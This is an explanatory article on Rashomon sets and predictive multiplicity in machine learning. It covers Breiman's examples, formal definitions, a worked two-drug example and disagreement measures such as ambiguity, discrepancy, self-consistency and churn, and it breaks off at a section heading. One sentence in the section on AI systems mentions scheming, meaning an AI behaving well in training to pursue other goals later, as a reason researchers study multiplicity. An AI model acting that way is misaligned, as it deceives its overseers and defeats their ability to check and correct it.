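# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity: how many near-equal models training allows, and how much they disagree

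## Breiman's Rashomon effect and the ideas needed to follow it

The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after the Japanese film Rashomon, in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about one event. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning now often call it model multiplicity, and they use the term predictive multiplicity when near-equal models give conflicting predictions for the same case. The effect matters when someone relies on a single fitted model, to explain a disease or turn down a loan, because the same data could just as well have led to another model.

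### Models, loss and training

A lender might have records of 10,000 past borrowers. Each record lists features, such as income and the number of missed payments, and an outcome, either repaid or defaulted. A model is a rule that turns the features of a case into a prediction. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts default when the total passes a threshold. The weights and the threshold are the model's parameters, the numbers that specify a particular model. Varying them produces a set of models called a hypothesis class, in this case the linear classifiers. Another class is decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions (such as "more than two missed payments?") with a prediction at the end of each branch.

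Choosing from a class takes a measure of how badly each model fits, and this is the loss. For yes-or-no outcomes the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average over $n$ cases is the error rate,

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

where $h$ is the model, $x_i$ the features of case $i$ and $y_i$ its outcome. For numerical outcomes, such as a price, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Training is the search through the hypothesis class for a model with a small loss on the data in hand, and the error on those data is the training error. The lender, though, cares about future applicants. To estimate the error on them, one sets some records aside before training and tries the finished model on these. That gives the test error.

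An overfitted model has low training error but high test error. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, imagines 20 points scattered around a parabola. A tenth-degree polynomial has eleven parameters, enough to bring the curve close to all 20 points, but it swings up and down between them and predicts new points badly. A straight line fits even the original 20 points poorly because it cannot follow the parabola's curve.

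Neural networks are a far larger class of models. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. The weights are the parameters: a few dozen in a small network, many billions in a large language model. No formula gives the best weights, so training starts from small random ones and changes them a little at a time to lower the loss, ideally until no small change lowers it further. That point is called a minimum, and different starting weights can lead to different minima. The training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of the field, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) class the seed as an arbitrary choice because developers can learn how it affects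 the model only by training the model and examining the result.

### Breiman's three examples

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) argued against the way most of his fellow statisticians worked. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to a "data modeling" culture. They assumed a form for the process that generated the data, fitted its parameters, and treated the result as information about the process. The other 2% treated the process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted. The Rashomon effect was one of his arguments against the data modeling culture.

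In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), as Breiman retells it, four people witness an incident in which one person dies and another is supposedly raped. In court they report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman saw something similar in statistics, where a class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error rate.

Breiman's first example is a linear regression, an equation that predicts a number as a weighted sum of variables. Suppose an analyst wants the best equation that uses five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five. The analyst usually picks the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, but many others generally come within 1% of that sum. To illustrate, Breiman made up three equations that would lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. The first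 uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28.

A medical data set later in Breiman's paper shows how this happens. Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School studied the survival of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each, and identified variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 as the important ones. In 1983 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron drew 500 new samples from the same patients, at random and with repeats, and redid the selection on each. None of Gregory's four variables was selected in more than 60% of the samples. Breiman traced part of this instability to variables 12 and 17, which are highly correlated. Adding one to an equation that already contains the other improves it little, so a small change in the sample determines which one is selected. Breiman's own method had an error of 14.3% with either variable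 alone and did no better with both.

The second example is decision trees. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data and grew the tree again, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He called this instability. It occurs when many models have about the same error, so that a slight change in the data makes the method choose a different model, which can have a very different form.

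For the third he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, drawing new random starting weights each time. The runs reached 32 distinct minima with about equal test error, and he wrote that each gave a different picture. The paper describes this experiment in only two sentences, without giving the size of the network or how Breiman told one minimum from another. The second omission matters for counting solutions, because swapping two units in a layer, together with their weights, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the 32 is best read as "many" rather than as an exact count.

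Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on loan data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, to predict who would default. Test accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, give or take about two points for each figure. They took four of the best models, scrambled one variable at a time across applicants, and recorded the factor by which each model's loss grew. A factor of 1.00 means that the model does not depend on the variable.

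| Model | Test accuracy | External risk score | Credit inquiries in last 6 months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (a curved boundary between classes) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
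| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Scrambling the values for share of credit in use raises the loss of the logistic regression by 23% but does not change the loss of the additive model, which predicts at least as well.

### What Breiman concluded, and his remedy

Two statisticians using different approaches can fit models to the same data that both pass the standard checks but give different accounts of how the outcome arises. The checks cannot show which account is right, because they give only a pass or a fail and rarely reject a model when there are more than a few variables. Breiman therefore concluded that what one learns from a fitted model is "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

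Other statisticians had seen the phenomenon before Breiman. He quotes the 1989 textbook by Peter McCullagh and John Nelder: "Data will often point with almost equal emphasis on several possible models". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the first author of the FICO comparison, says in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that it was first observed in the 1980s at the latest.

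In a comment published with Breiman's paper, D. R. Cox argued that fit should not be the primary basis for choosing a model. He said a model should connect with background knowledge and have parameters that mean something in the subject. If he is right, a tie in predictive accuracy is less troubling, because other criteria can break it. But an analyst with hundreds of poorly understood variables may have no such criteria.

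Breiman's remedy was to combine many models instead of choosing one. His *Bagging Predictors* (1994) had described a way to do this by resampling the data with repeats, training a model on each sample, and averaging the predictions, or taking a vote when the prediction is a class. Averaging helps most when the method is unstable. He cites a 2000 study that predicted whether chemicals were toxic using logistic regressions cut down from 15 variables to four. The average of many such regressions was significantly more accurate on test data than a single one, and more stable. Breiman called averaging "one possible fix" and said the problem needed serious attention.

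Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, doubt that averaging models settles the question Breiman raised. Many different averages may fit the data equally well, so the analyst would still have to choose among them. They propose examining the whole Rashomon set, meaning all the models in a hypothesis class that perform within a chosen tolerance of a reference model, and reporting the least and the most that any of them depends on a given variable. If even the least is large, every good model in the class depends heavily on that variable.

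Alexander D'Amour, a statistician at Google, raises a different objection in *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021). He points out that when several contradictory causal accounts fit the evidence equally well, their average is rarely the true one. Both objections are compatible with Breiman's accuracy gains, since averaging makes predictions steadier even though it is a poor way to find out which of 32 pictures is right.

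### Rudin's reassessment

Breiman also argued that accurate prediction generally requires complex models, so one has to give up either accuracy or understanding. He called this the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts the Rashomon effect and uses it to reject the Occam dilemma.

She starts from the observation that simple models can often approximate complicated ones, as a shallow tree can approximate a deep one. If every complicated model in a class has a simple counterpart that predicts almost the same, a wide enough region of good models must contain some simple ones. Noise tends to widen this region. When outcomes are partly random even for people with identical features, as with loan defaults or reoffending, a model's measured loss varies more from sample to sample and flexible models overfit. The analyst then has to use a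 smaller class, and a larger fraction of that class looks about equally good.

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because by "simple" he meant linear models and the trees grown by CART, his 1984 program. CART picks one question at a time by rule of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall. Computers of the time could not have done that search, but modern programs can. On the FICO data, one of them took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven end points that was about 72% accurate, level with boosted trees and neural networks.

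She also points to evidence that Breiman had seen. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), reported in another of the printed comments that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all did equally well on test data. The smallest of them, a plain additive scorecard, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin replies that it is the norm for noisy tabular data.

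Breiman's figures partly support her. In letter recognition, where each case has one right answer, a single CART tree had a test error of 12.4% and a forest of trees 3.4%. On diabetes data, which are much noisier, the errors were closer, at 25.3% and 24.2%. A data set on types of glass fits less well, with an error of 30.4% for the tree and 22.0% for the forest. CART's weakness may explain that gap, but Breiman had no optimised trees for comparison.

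Rudin does not extend the claim to images and language, where labels are far less random and very large neural networks dominate, and she says the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. D'Amour holds that it is stronger in model families with many more degrees of freedom, and large neural networks are his main case. They disagree partly because they mean different things by the effect. Rudin is considering whether simple models can match complex ones, and they cannot when the task is recognising a chair in a photograph. D'Amour is comparing networks of the same design, which can match in test accuracy while differing in much else.

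### From explanations to predictions about people

Breiman worried about scientists who read too much into a model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) showed that the Rashomon effect also matters for the many models now used only to predict. Two equally accurate classifiers may label everyone in the data alike and differ only in which variables they rely on, which is the case that concerned Breiman. They may also make the same number of mistakes but about different people. Then one model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, an equally accurate one predicts that he will not, and what happens to him depends on which model somebody chose. Marx and colleagues suggest that a court might do better to ignore the prediction for such a person, or not to use the model at all. Of the 80 papers on multiplicity that Ganesh and colleagues found, 35% deal with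 conflicting predictions.

People who study AI systems have also become interested in the effect, for a reason Breiman's hundred training runs already showed. D'Amour and 39 colleagues in effect repeated that experiment on image classifiers, language models and medical systems. They trained several copies of each, which usually differed only in their random starting weights. The copies had nearly the same test scores but behaved differently on blurred pictures or on sentences with the gender of a pronoun changed. Training a large network thus produces one of an unknown number of solutions, and researchers can't tell from the test score which kind they have. Researchers now study how many solutions there are and what share of them behave in a given way. The answers matter for, among other things, the dispute over scheming, in which an AI system would behave well in training in order to pursue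 other goals later.

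## What a Rashomon set is and which models belong to it

Before anyone can count near-equal models, or measure how far they disagree, they have to decide which models qualify. The usual way is to pick a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, a loss $L$ measured on some data, a baseline model $h_0$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The Rashomon set then contains every model in the class whose loss exceeds the baseline's by at most $\varepsilon$:

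$$R(\varepsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le L(h_0) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Marx and colleagues call this the ε-level set and use the error rate as the loss. If the baseline has an error rate of 20% and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model in the class with an error rate of up to 21% belongs to the set. The class, loss, data, baseline and tolerance are all choices, and changing any of them can change which models belong.

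### Four classifiers that tie

Marx and colleagues constructed a small data set on which equally accurate models disagree about everyone. It has 100 people and two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with 25 people for each combination. Suppose the features record whether a patient took each of two drugs, and + means the patient recovered. Either drug works alone, but together they cancel out.

A linear classifier with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $t$ predicts + when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > t$. No choice of these numbers gets all four groups right. Predicting − for patients who took neither drug requires $t \ge 0$. Predicting + for those who took one drug requires $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$, so $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \ge t$. The classifier then wrongly predicts + for patients who took both. Patients in the same group have identical features, so a model gets all 25 right or none. The best possible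 score is therefore 75 out of 100, and four linear classifiers reach it.

| Group (25 patients each) | Outcome | A: $x_1+x_2>0.5$ | B: $x_2-x_1>0.5$ | C: $x_1-x_2>0.5$ | D: $x_1+x_2<1.5$ | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug (0,0) | − | − | − | − | **+** | − |
| Second only (0,1) | + | + | + | **−** | + | + |
| First only (1,0) | + | + | **−** | + | + | + |
| Both drugs (1,1) | − | **+** | − | − | − | − |
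| Number right | | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 |

Bold marks the wrong predictions. Any two classifiers disagree on 50 patients, the 25 that one gets wrong and the 25 that the other gets wrong. For every patient, one classifier disagrees with the other three. All four belong to the Rashomon set even with a tolerance of zero, and they would still tie if tested on more patients of the same kind.

A majority vote of the four classifiers gets all 100 patients right, because each classifier fails on a different group and the other three outvote it. The vote is more accurate than any model in the hypothesis class, but it is not a linear classifier, so it lies outside both that class and the Rashomon set. Voting would not have helped if all four had failed on the same group.

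### How each choice changes the membership

Suppose the analyst allows decision trees of depth two instead of linear classifiers. A tree that splits on one drug and then on the other classifies all 100 patients correctly, so the baseline error falls to zero. With a tolerance of ten points, a model that predicts like A, B, C or D no longer belongs to the Rashomon set.

Among the linear classifiers, any tolerance below 25 percentage points gives the same four patterns of predictions, because the error rate changes in steps of 25 points. A tolerance of exactly 25 points adds six more patterns, including the one that predicts recovery for everybody. Real data have finer steps, but Marx and colleagues warn that a small change in tolerance may still greatly change the measured disagreement.

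A poor baseline makes the set too large. Some programs grow a tree greedily, adding a question only if it improves the predictions by itself. In the drug data neither question does, because half of the patients who took the first drug recovered and so did half of those who didn't, and the same is true of the second drug. The resulting tree has no questions, so it makes the same prediction for everyone and is wrong about half of them. With that tree as the baseline and a tolerance of one percentage point, 11 of the 16 possible patterns of predictions qualify, compared with only one when the best tree is the baseline. Marx and colleagues therefore use a baseline that they can prove has the lowest error rate in the class.

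The choice of loss matters because training programs often minimise a smoother substitute for the error rate. Logistic regression, for example, minimises the log loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On the drug data, the best logistic regression gives every patient a 50% chance of recovery, for a log loss of 0.69. Models with weights very close to zero do almost as well, but with a cut-off at 50%, some of them classify 75 patients correctly and others only 25. A logistic regression that classifies like A and gives 90% probability to the correct outcome in each group it gets right has a log loss of 1.73, because the weighted sum makes it give 99.9% probability to the wrong outcome in the remaining group. Marx and colleagues count conflicts using the error rate itself, since a substitute could make the count too high or too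 low.

They measure that error on the training data. This is reasonable for simple model classes, which rarely overfit, but for large neural networks the loss has to be measured on data held back from training.

Ganesh and colleagues think even this is too narrow, because developers also choose how to collect and clean the data. They put two models in the same Rashomon set if the models' scores differ by no more than a chosen threshold on every chosen measure, which may include fairness as well as accuracy. The models may belong to different classes or be trained on different data sets. This definition is closer to what developers do, but it only compares pairs. With a threshold of one percentage point, a model that is 79% accurate ties with one at 80% and one at 78%, but those two do not tie with each other, so getting a definite set still requires choosing a baseline to compare models with.

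### How wide the tolerance should be

A model that performs slightly worse on the training data may turn out to be the best one in use, so a small difference is a weak reason to exclude it. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in use. One way to choose the tolerance is to compute a confidence interval for the error on new cases. If a lender's model is wrong on about 20% of 1,000 held-back records, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either way. With 100,000 records, it extends about 0.25 points. A tolerance of one point is therefore rather narrow for the smaller test and wide for the larger one.

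The drawback of a wide tolerance is that it admits models that really are worse. No single value avoids both risks. Marx and colleagues compute their measures for every possible tolerance and plot the results, so readers can see how much they depend on the tolerance.

### Models that exist and models that training reaches

A model belongs to $R(\varepsilon)$ if it is in the class and its loss is low enough, whether or not any training run would find it. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, also use an "empirical" Rashomon set. A developer builds one by running a randomised training procedure repeatedly and keeping the models whose error is below a fixed ceiling.

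The two sets can be very different. On the drug data, logistic regression arrives at the same model from any starting weights, one that gives everybody a 50% chance, and never reaches any of the four classifiers with 75% accuracy. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) reports that on real data, the greedy program CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set of the best small trees. Even a procedure that does produce models in the set may find only some of them, so Marx and colleagues warn that using a sample of models may undercount the conflicts.

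Whether to consider every near-equal model or only those that training reaches depends on the question. If a rejected loan applicant asks whether an equally accurate model would have approved her, any such model counts, even if training would not reach it. A developer who wants to know whether a new training seed would change the decisions needs the models that training reaches. Nobody can list every near-equal model for a large neural network, so researchers study the ones they have trained.

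Anyone measuring a Rashomon set also has to decide when two models are the same. Doubling the weights and the threshold of classifier A changes all three parameters but none of its predictions. A tree that splits on the second drug first makes the same predictions as one that splits on the first drug first. Swapping units in a neural network produces vast numbers of such duplicates. Two different functions may also agree on every case in the data and differ only on new kinds of input. The size of a Rashomon set therefore depends heavily on whether one counts parameter settings, functions or patterns of predictions. In the drug example, infinitely many settings of the weights and threshold tie for the best score, but they produce only four patterns of predictions.

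### Where the multiplicity comes from, and whether more data removes it

Parikh divides the causes of multiplicity into statistical, structural and procedural ones. Statistical multiplicity arises because data are limited and noisy, so a better model and a worse one can score the same on them. For a class of complexity $d$ and a sample of $n$ cases, the gap between measured and true error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as much data halves this bound. Parikh says that statistical multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data if the class contains the true process, but this also requires the tolerance to shrink as the data grow. If the tolerance stays at one point, every model whose true error is within one point of the best model's remains in the set, however much data there is.

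Structural multiplicity is a property of the problem. The loss may have several equally low minima, or the data may lack a relevant variable. Parikh also gives a three-variable example in which X and Z are unrelated once Y is known. X may cause Y, which then causes Z, or Y may cause both X and Z. Both accounts fit the data exactly, but intervening on X would change Z only if X causes Y. More observations of the same kind cannot distinguish the two accounts, but an experiment could.

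Procedural multiplicity comes from the seed, stopping point and model class people choose when they train models. The tie in the drug example is procedural, since the same four linear classifiers would still tie with 25 million patients in each group. Adding a feature that records whether a patient took both drugs would break the tie, because a linear classifier could then classify every patient correctly.

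More data therefore removes only statistical multiplicity. Structural and procedural multiplicity are harder to tell apart. Parikh cites D'Amour and colleagues' work on retrained networks under both, and acknowledges that multiplicity is hard to attribute cleanly to one source. A network's loss has many minima, which is structural, and the seed affects which one training finds, which is procedural. Fixing the seed can give a developer the same model every time, but the other minima still exist.

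### How multiplicity differs from uncertainty and variance

Researchers already had ways to describe shaky predictions before they studied multiplicity. Ganesh and colleagues start with predictive uncertainty, which they write as

$$U(x) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P(\theta \mid D)}[P(y \mid x, \theta)]\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's parameters and $D$ is the training data. The formula averages the predicted probabilities for case $x$ over all models, weighting each model by how plausible it is given the data. $H$ is the entropy of that average. For a yes-or-no outcome, it ranges from 0 bits when the prediction is certain to 1 bit when it is 50:50. To compare multiplicity with uncertainty, Ganesh and colleagues temporarily define multiplicity by the same formula, but average only over the Rashomon set.

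This definition restricts multiplicity to models good enough to use, but it does not distinguish disagreement between models from uncertainty they share. Suppose every good model gives one borrower a 50% chance of default, while for another borrower half of the good models give 0% and the other half 100%. In both cases the average prediction is 50% and its entropy is 1 bit, but the models disagree only about the second borrower. Later in the paper, Ganesh and colleagues use the variance of the predictions across the Rashomon set, which is 0 for the first borrower and 0.25 for the second.

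Ganesh and colleagues say that when an outcome is close to random, studying alternative models adds little and reporting the uncertainty is enough. Studying multiplicity is more useful for finding out how a developer's choices affect the result. Models that estimate their own uncertainty do not necessarily show less multiplicity. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested a type of neural network that accounts for how far a new case lies from its training cases. It sometimes showed more multiplicity than an ordinary network, although its uncertainty estimates helped identify the unstable predictions.

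Statisticians also use "variance" for one of the three parts of a method's expected error. The other two are bias, which is the error that remains because the method cannot fit the true pattern, and noise, which no model can remove. Variance in this sense is how much the prediction for a case would change if we applied the same method to a new data set. Multiplicity is about how different models compare on the same data. Logistic regression on the drug data has low variance, because with any large new sample it would again predict a chance of about 50% for everyone. But the multiplicity among linear classifiers is as high as it can be, because for every patient some equally accurate classifier makes a different prediction.

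Still, the two often occur together. Watson-Daniels and colleagues looked at test cases whose predictions changed after an update to the training data, and often found that near-equal models trained on the original data had already disagreed on most of them.

### Bad members and Modrák's objection

Multiverse analysis, which social scientists have been debating, produces a similar collection. Researchers run every defensible version of a study and report all the results. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe one that re-examined a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. It combined seven choices, such as which outliers to drop, into 1,728 versions, and whether the claim held depended on those choices.

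Modrák (2026) criticises multiverse analysis in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt*. Linde and colleagues report that the "manufacturing of doubt" occurs when researchers present a wide spread of results and play down the choices behind them. A large collection of analyses is then a weakness if it includes bad ones, since these can widen the spread without adding information about the question.

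A dispute in political science shows how many unjustified models a set can contain. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion versions of analyses in their field and concluded that its findings were fragile. Auspurg replied that many versions were unjustified, for example because they left out a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. When she re-examined one application, only 1,152 of 92,160 versions met her rules, according to *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026). Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested".

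The objection has less force against a Rashomon set, because every member must pass an accuracy test. In the standard definition, all the models also predict the same outcome from the same data, whereas the versions in a multiverse may estimate different quantities and have no common score. But a model that relies on a legally forbidden variable can still pass the test, and so can a worse model if the tolerance is wide. Ganesh and colleagues propose a broader definition that also covers different ways of preparing the data, so it is closer to a multiverse and more open to the objection.

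A model that doesn't belong in the set undermines some claims more than others. If all the models in the set agree about a patient, they will still agree after the ones that don't belong are removed. The same is true of a finding that every model depends heavily on a variable. A claim that some good model disagrees is more fragile, because the disagreement may come from a single model that doesn't belong. The reported share of models that make a given prediction can be too high or too low. Linde and colleagues make the related point that the most frequent result in a multiverse is no more likely to be correct than any other.

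One response is to justify what the set includes. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) ask whether there are principled grounds for treating the options in a decision as equivalent or non-equivalent. When this is unclear, they recommend running the alternatives as an openly exploratory analysis. By this test, two training seeds are equivalent, but training on correct records is not equivalent to training on records known to contain errors.

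Many cases are harder than these. In the drug example, a doctor might adopt the reasonable-sounding rule that taking a drug must never change a model's prediction from recovery to no recovery. Only classifier A satisfies this rule, so the disagreement disappears. But the rule is false for these patients. Classifier A wrongly predicts recovery for the 25 who took both drugs and did not recover, while the three excluded classifiers predict their outcomes correctly.

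## Measuring how much near-equal models disagree

Once an analyst has decided which models belong to a Rashomon set, they can measure how much the models disagree in several reasonable ways, and the results can differ widely. For the four linear classifiers that each get 75 of the 100 drug patients right, the disagreement is 100%, 50% or 25%, depending on the measure.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

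Marx and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of cases whose prediction some model in the set would change:

$$\mathrm{Amb}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)].$$

The maximum is 1 if at least one model disagrees with the baseline $h_0$ about case $i$, and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change on switching from the baseline to one other model. In the formula, the maximum moves outside the sum:

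$$\mathrm{Disc}(\varepsilon) = \max_{h \in R(\varepsilon)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)].$$

A single model now has to produce all the changes at once, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity.

With classifier A as the baseline, B disagrees with it about the patients who took only the first drug, C about those who took only the second, and D about those who took neither. All three disagree with A about the patients who took both. Every patient's prediction therefore depends on the choice of model, so ambiguity is 100%. Discrepancy is only 50%, because B, C and D each differ from A on 50 patients.

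Ambiguity is the share of people whom at least one equally good model would have treated differently. Marx and colleagues think these people should be able to contest their predictions and have a say in which model is chosen. If a lender stopped using its model for all of them, it would have to decide that share of applications some other way. Discrepancy matters more to a lender that is considering replacing its model and wants to know how many decisions could change.

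Ambiguity and discrepancy can differ by much more than a factor of two. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) gives the example of a data set of 1,000 cases and a tolerance that allows one error. A rich enough hypothesis class contains, for each case, a model that gets only that case wrong, so ambiguity is 100%. Switching from a perfect baseline to any of these models changes only one prediction, so discrepancy is 0.1%. High ambiguity therefore doesn't show that any two models differ much.

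### How accuracy limits disagreement

Two models that disagree about a case cannot both be right about it. Every disagreement therefore falls on a case that at least one of them gets wrong:

$$\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)] \le \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i] + \mathbf{1}[h_0(x_i) \neq y_i].$$

Averaging over all cases shows that the share of disagreements is at most $\hat{R}(h) + \hat{R}(h_0)$, the sum of the two error rates. A model in the Rashomon set has an error rate of at most $\hat{R}(h_0) + \varepsilon$, so

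$$\mathrm{Disc}(\varepsilon) \le 2\hat{R}(h_0) + \varepsilon.$$

For the drug classifiers, the right-hand side is 2 × 25% + 0, or 50%, which equals their discrepancy. They reach the bound because no two of them make the same mistake. With two classes, the share of disagreements equals the sum of the error rates minus twice the share of cases that both models get wrong. Two models that each misclassify 20% of people could disagree on 40% of them, but if they share half of their mistakes, they disagree on only 20%.

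A less accurate baseline raises this bound, which is one reason Marx and colleagues want the best possible baseline. The bound does not apply to ambiguity, which is 100% in the 1,000-case example even though the baseline is perfect.

A high error rate also does not mean that models disagree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the same upper limit for a pair of neural networks, but notes that a training procedure with no randomness produces identical models every time, however inaccurate they are. Researchers therefore have to measure disagreement separately from accuracy.

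### How often two models disagree

Ambiguity counts a person the same way whether one model in a thousand disagrees or half of them do, but the difference matters a lot to someone who wants to know how much a decision depended on luck. Pairwise disagreement measures this difference. It is the chance that two different models, picked at random from the set, make different predictions for a given person. For each patient in the drug example, three classifiers make the same prediction and one makes a different one. Three of the six possible pairs include the classifier that differs, so the pairwise disagreement is 50%.

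Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, turn this around and ask how often models agree. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two models from the same training process make the same prediction for a case when each has learned from a different sample of the data. To estimate it, they resample the training data $B$ times, train a model on each sample, and count the $B_0$ models that predict one class and the $B_1$ that predict the other:

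$$\widehat{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

Four models split three to one have a self-consistency of 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. With 1,000 models, the value is 0.998 if one model disagrees with the rest and just under 0.5 if they split evenly. An even split gives the lowest possible value, and even then two models picked at random agree about half the time. A self-consistency of 0.6 may look acceptable, but it is therefore close to the worst possible result.

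Self-consistency depends on how often the training process produces each model. If it produced the four drug classifiers equally often, self-consistency would be 62.5% for every patient instead of 50%, because two runs would sometimes produce the same classifier. The measure also doesn't take the true outcomes into account, so it is 100% for a person even if every model is wrong about them. As Cooper and colleagues define it, self-consistency covers every model the process produces, including any too inaccurate to belong to a Rashomon set.

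*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) extends self-consistency to Rashomon sets and derives a tight lower bound on its average over a data set. A bound of this kind can be derived from error rates alone. With two classes, if a share $q_i$ of the models are wrong about case $i$, two independently drawn models disagree about it with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$. The average of $q_i$ over all cases is the models' average error rate, $\bar{e}$. Because $2q(1-q)$ flattens out as $q$ rises towards one half, average disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread evenly across cases, and it is at most $2\bar{e}(1-\bar{e})$. At an average error rate of 25%, average disagreement is at most 37.5%, so average self-consistency is at least 62.5%. The drug classifiers also reach exactly this limit.

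Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a simpler number, the conflict ratio. It is the share of models that give a person the less common prediction, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. For every drug patient it is 0.25. They also define δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. For the drug data, it is 100% at δ = 0, where it equals ordinary ambiguity, and zero at δ = 0.3.

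Another measure is obscurity, which, in the version that *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) uses, is the share of the other near-best models that disagree with the best model about a case. If classifier A is in use, obscurity is 100% for patients who took both drugs, since only A predicts that they recover, and 33% for everyone else. The conflict ratio is the same for all four groups because it does not depend on which model is in use. Obscurity would be more useful to a patient who wants to challenge a prediction by A.

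Adding models to a set can lower any of these averages. Suppose two models disagree about a loan applicant, so that pairwise disagreement is 100% and the conflict ratio is 0.5. If eight more models join the set and all approve her, pairwise disagreement falls to 20% and the conflict ratio to 0.1. She still counts towards ambiguity, however many models are added. A sample of models can therefore understate ambiguity but never overstate it, whereas it can err in either direction on an average. Frohnapfel and colleagues found both effects with decision trees. On recidivism data, 500 trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for the complete set of more than two million. For δ above 0, the small samples tended to overestimate δ-ambiguity on two data sets and underestimate it on a third.

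The averages also depend on what varies between training runs. In another experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues drew half of the cases from a region where the two classes overlap completely, so the correct conflict ratio there was 0.5. They trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 records, varying only the settings and the seed, and the trees behaved much alike even in that region. When they resampled the training data instead, 200 trees were enough to come close to the correct ratio. A low conflict ratio may therefore only mean that the developer varied too little between runs.

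### Churn

Companies often retrain a model that is already in use, and some predictions change. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, study this as churn. For an old model $h_A$ and a new model $h_B$, it is the share of cases on which they differ:

$$C(h_A, h_B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h_A(x_i) \neq h_B(x_i)].$$

Watson-Daniels and colleagues give an example in which an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. At best, the new model corrects one mistake in every 100 cases, for a churn of 1%. At worst, it corrects all ten old mistakes and makes nine new ones, for a churn of 19%. Eighteen of those 19 changes cancel out in the accuracy figure. Cormier and colleagues call such changes "unnecessary churn", but they can still affect individuals, for example by turning a borrower's approval into a refusal.

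If the new model belongs to the old model's Rashomon set, churn on the same cases cannot exceed discrepancy. But a model trained on new data may fall outside that set, and churn could then exceed discrepancy.

A developer may also want to know which predictions retraining is likely to flip. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) recommends training one extra model on a resampled version of the data and ranking the cases by the churn between the two models. On all eight held-out data sets, this ranking was better than the entropy of a single model's prediction at identifying the predictions that retraining would flip, but it requires another training run, while entropy requires no extra computation. The result suggests that a model's uncertainty about a case is an imperfect guide to whether retraining would change the prediction.

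### When models predict probabilities

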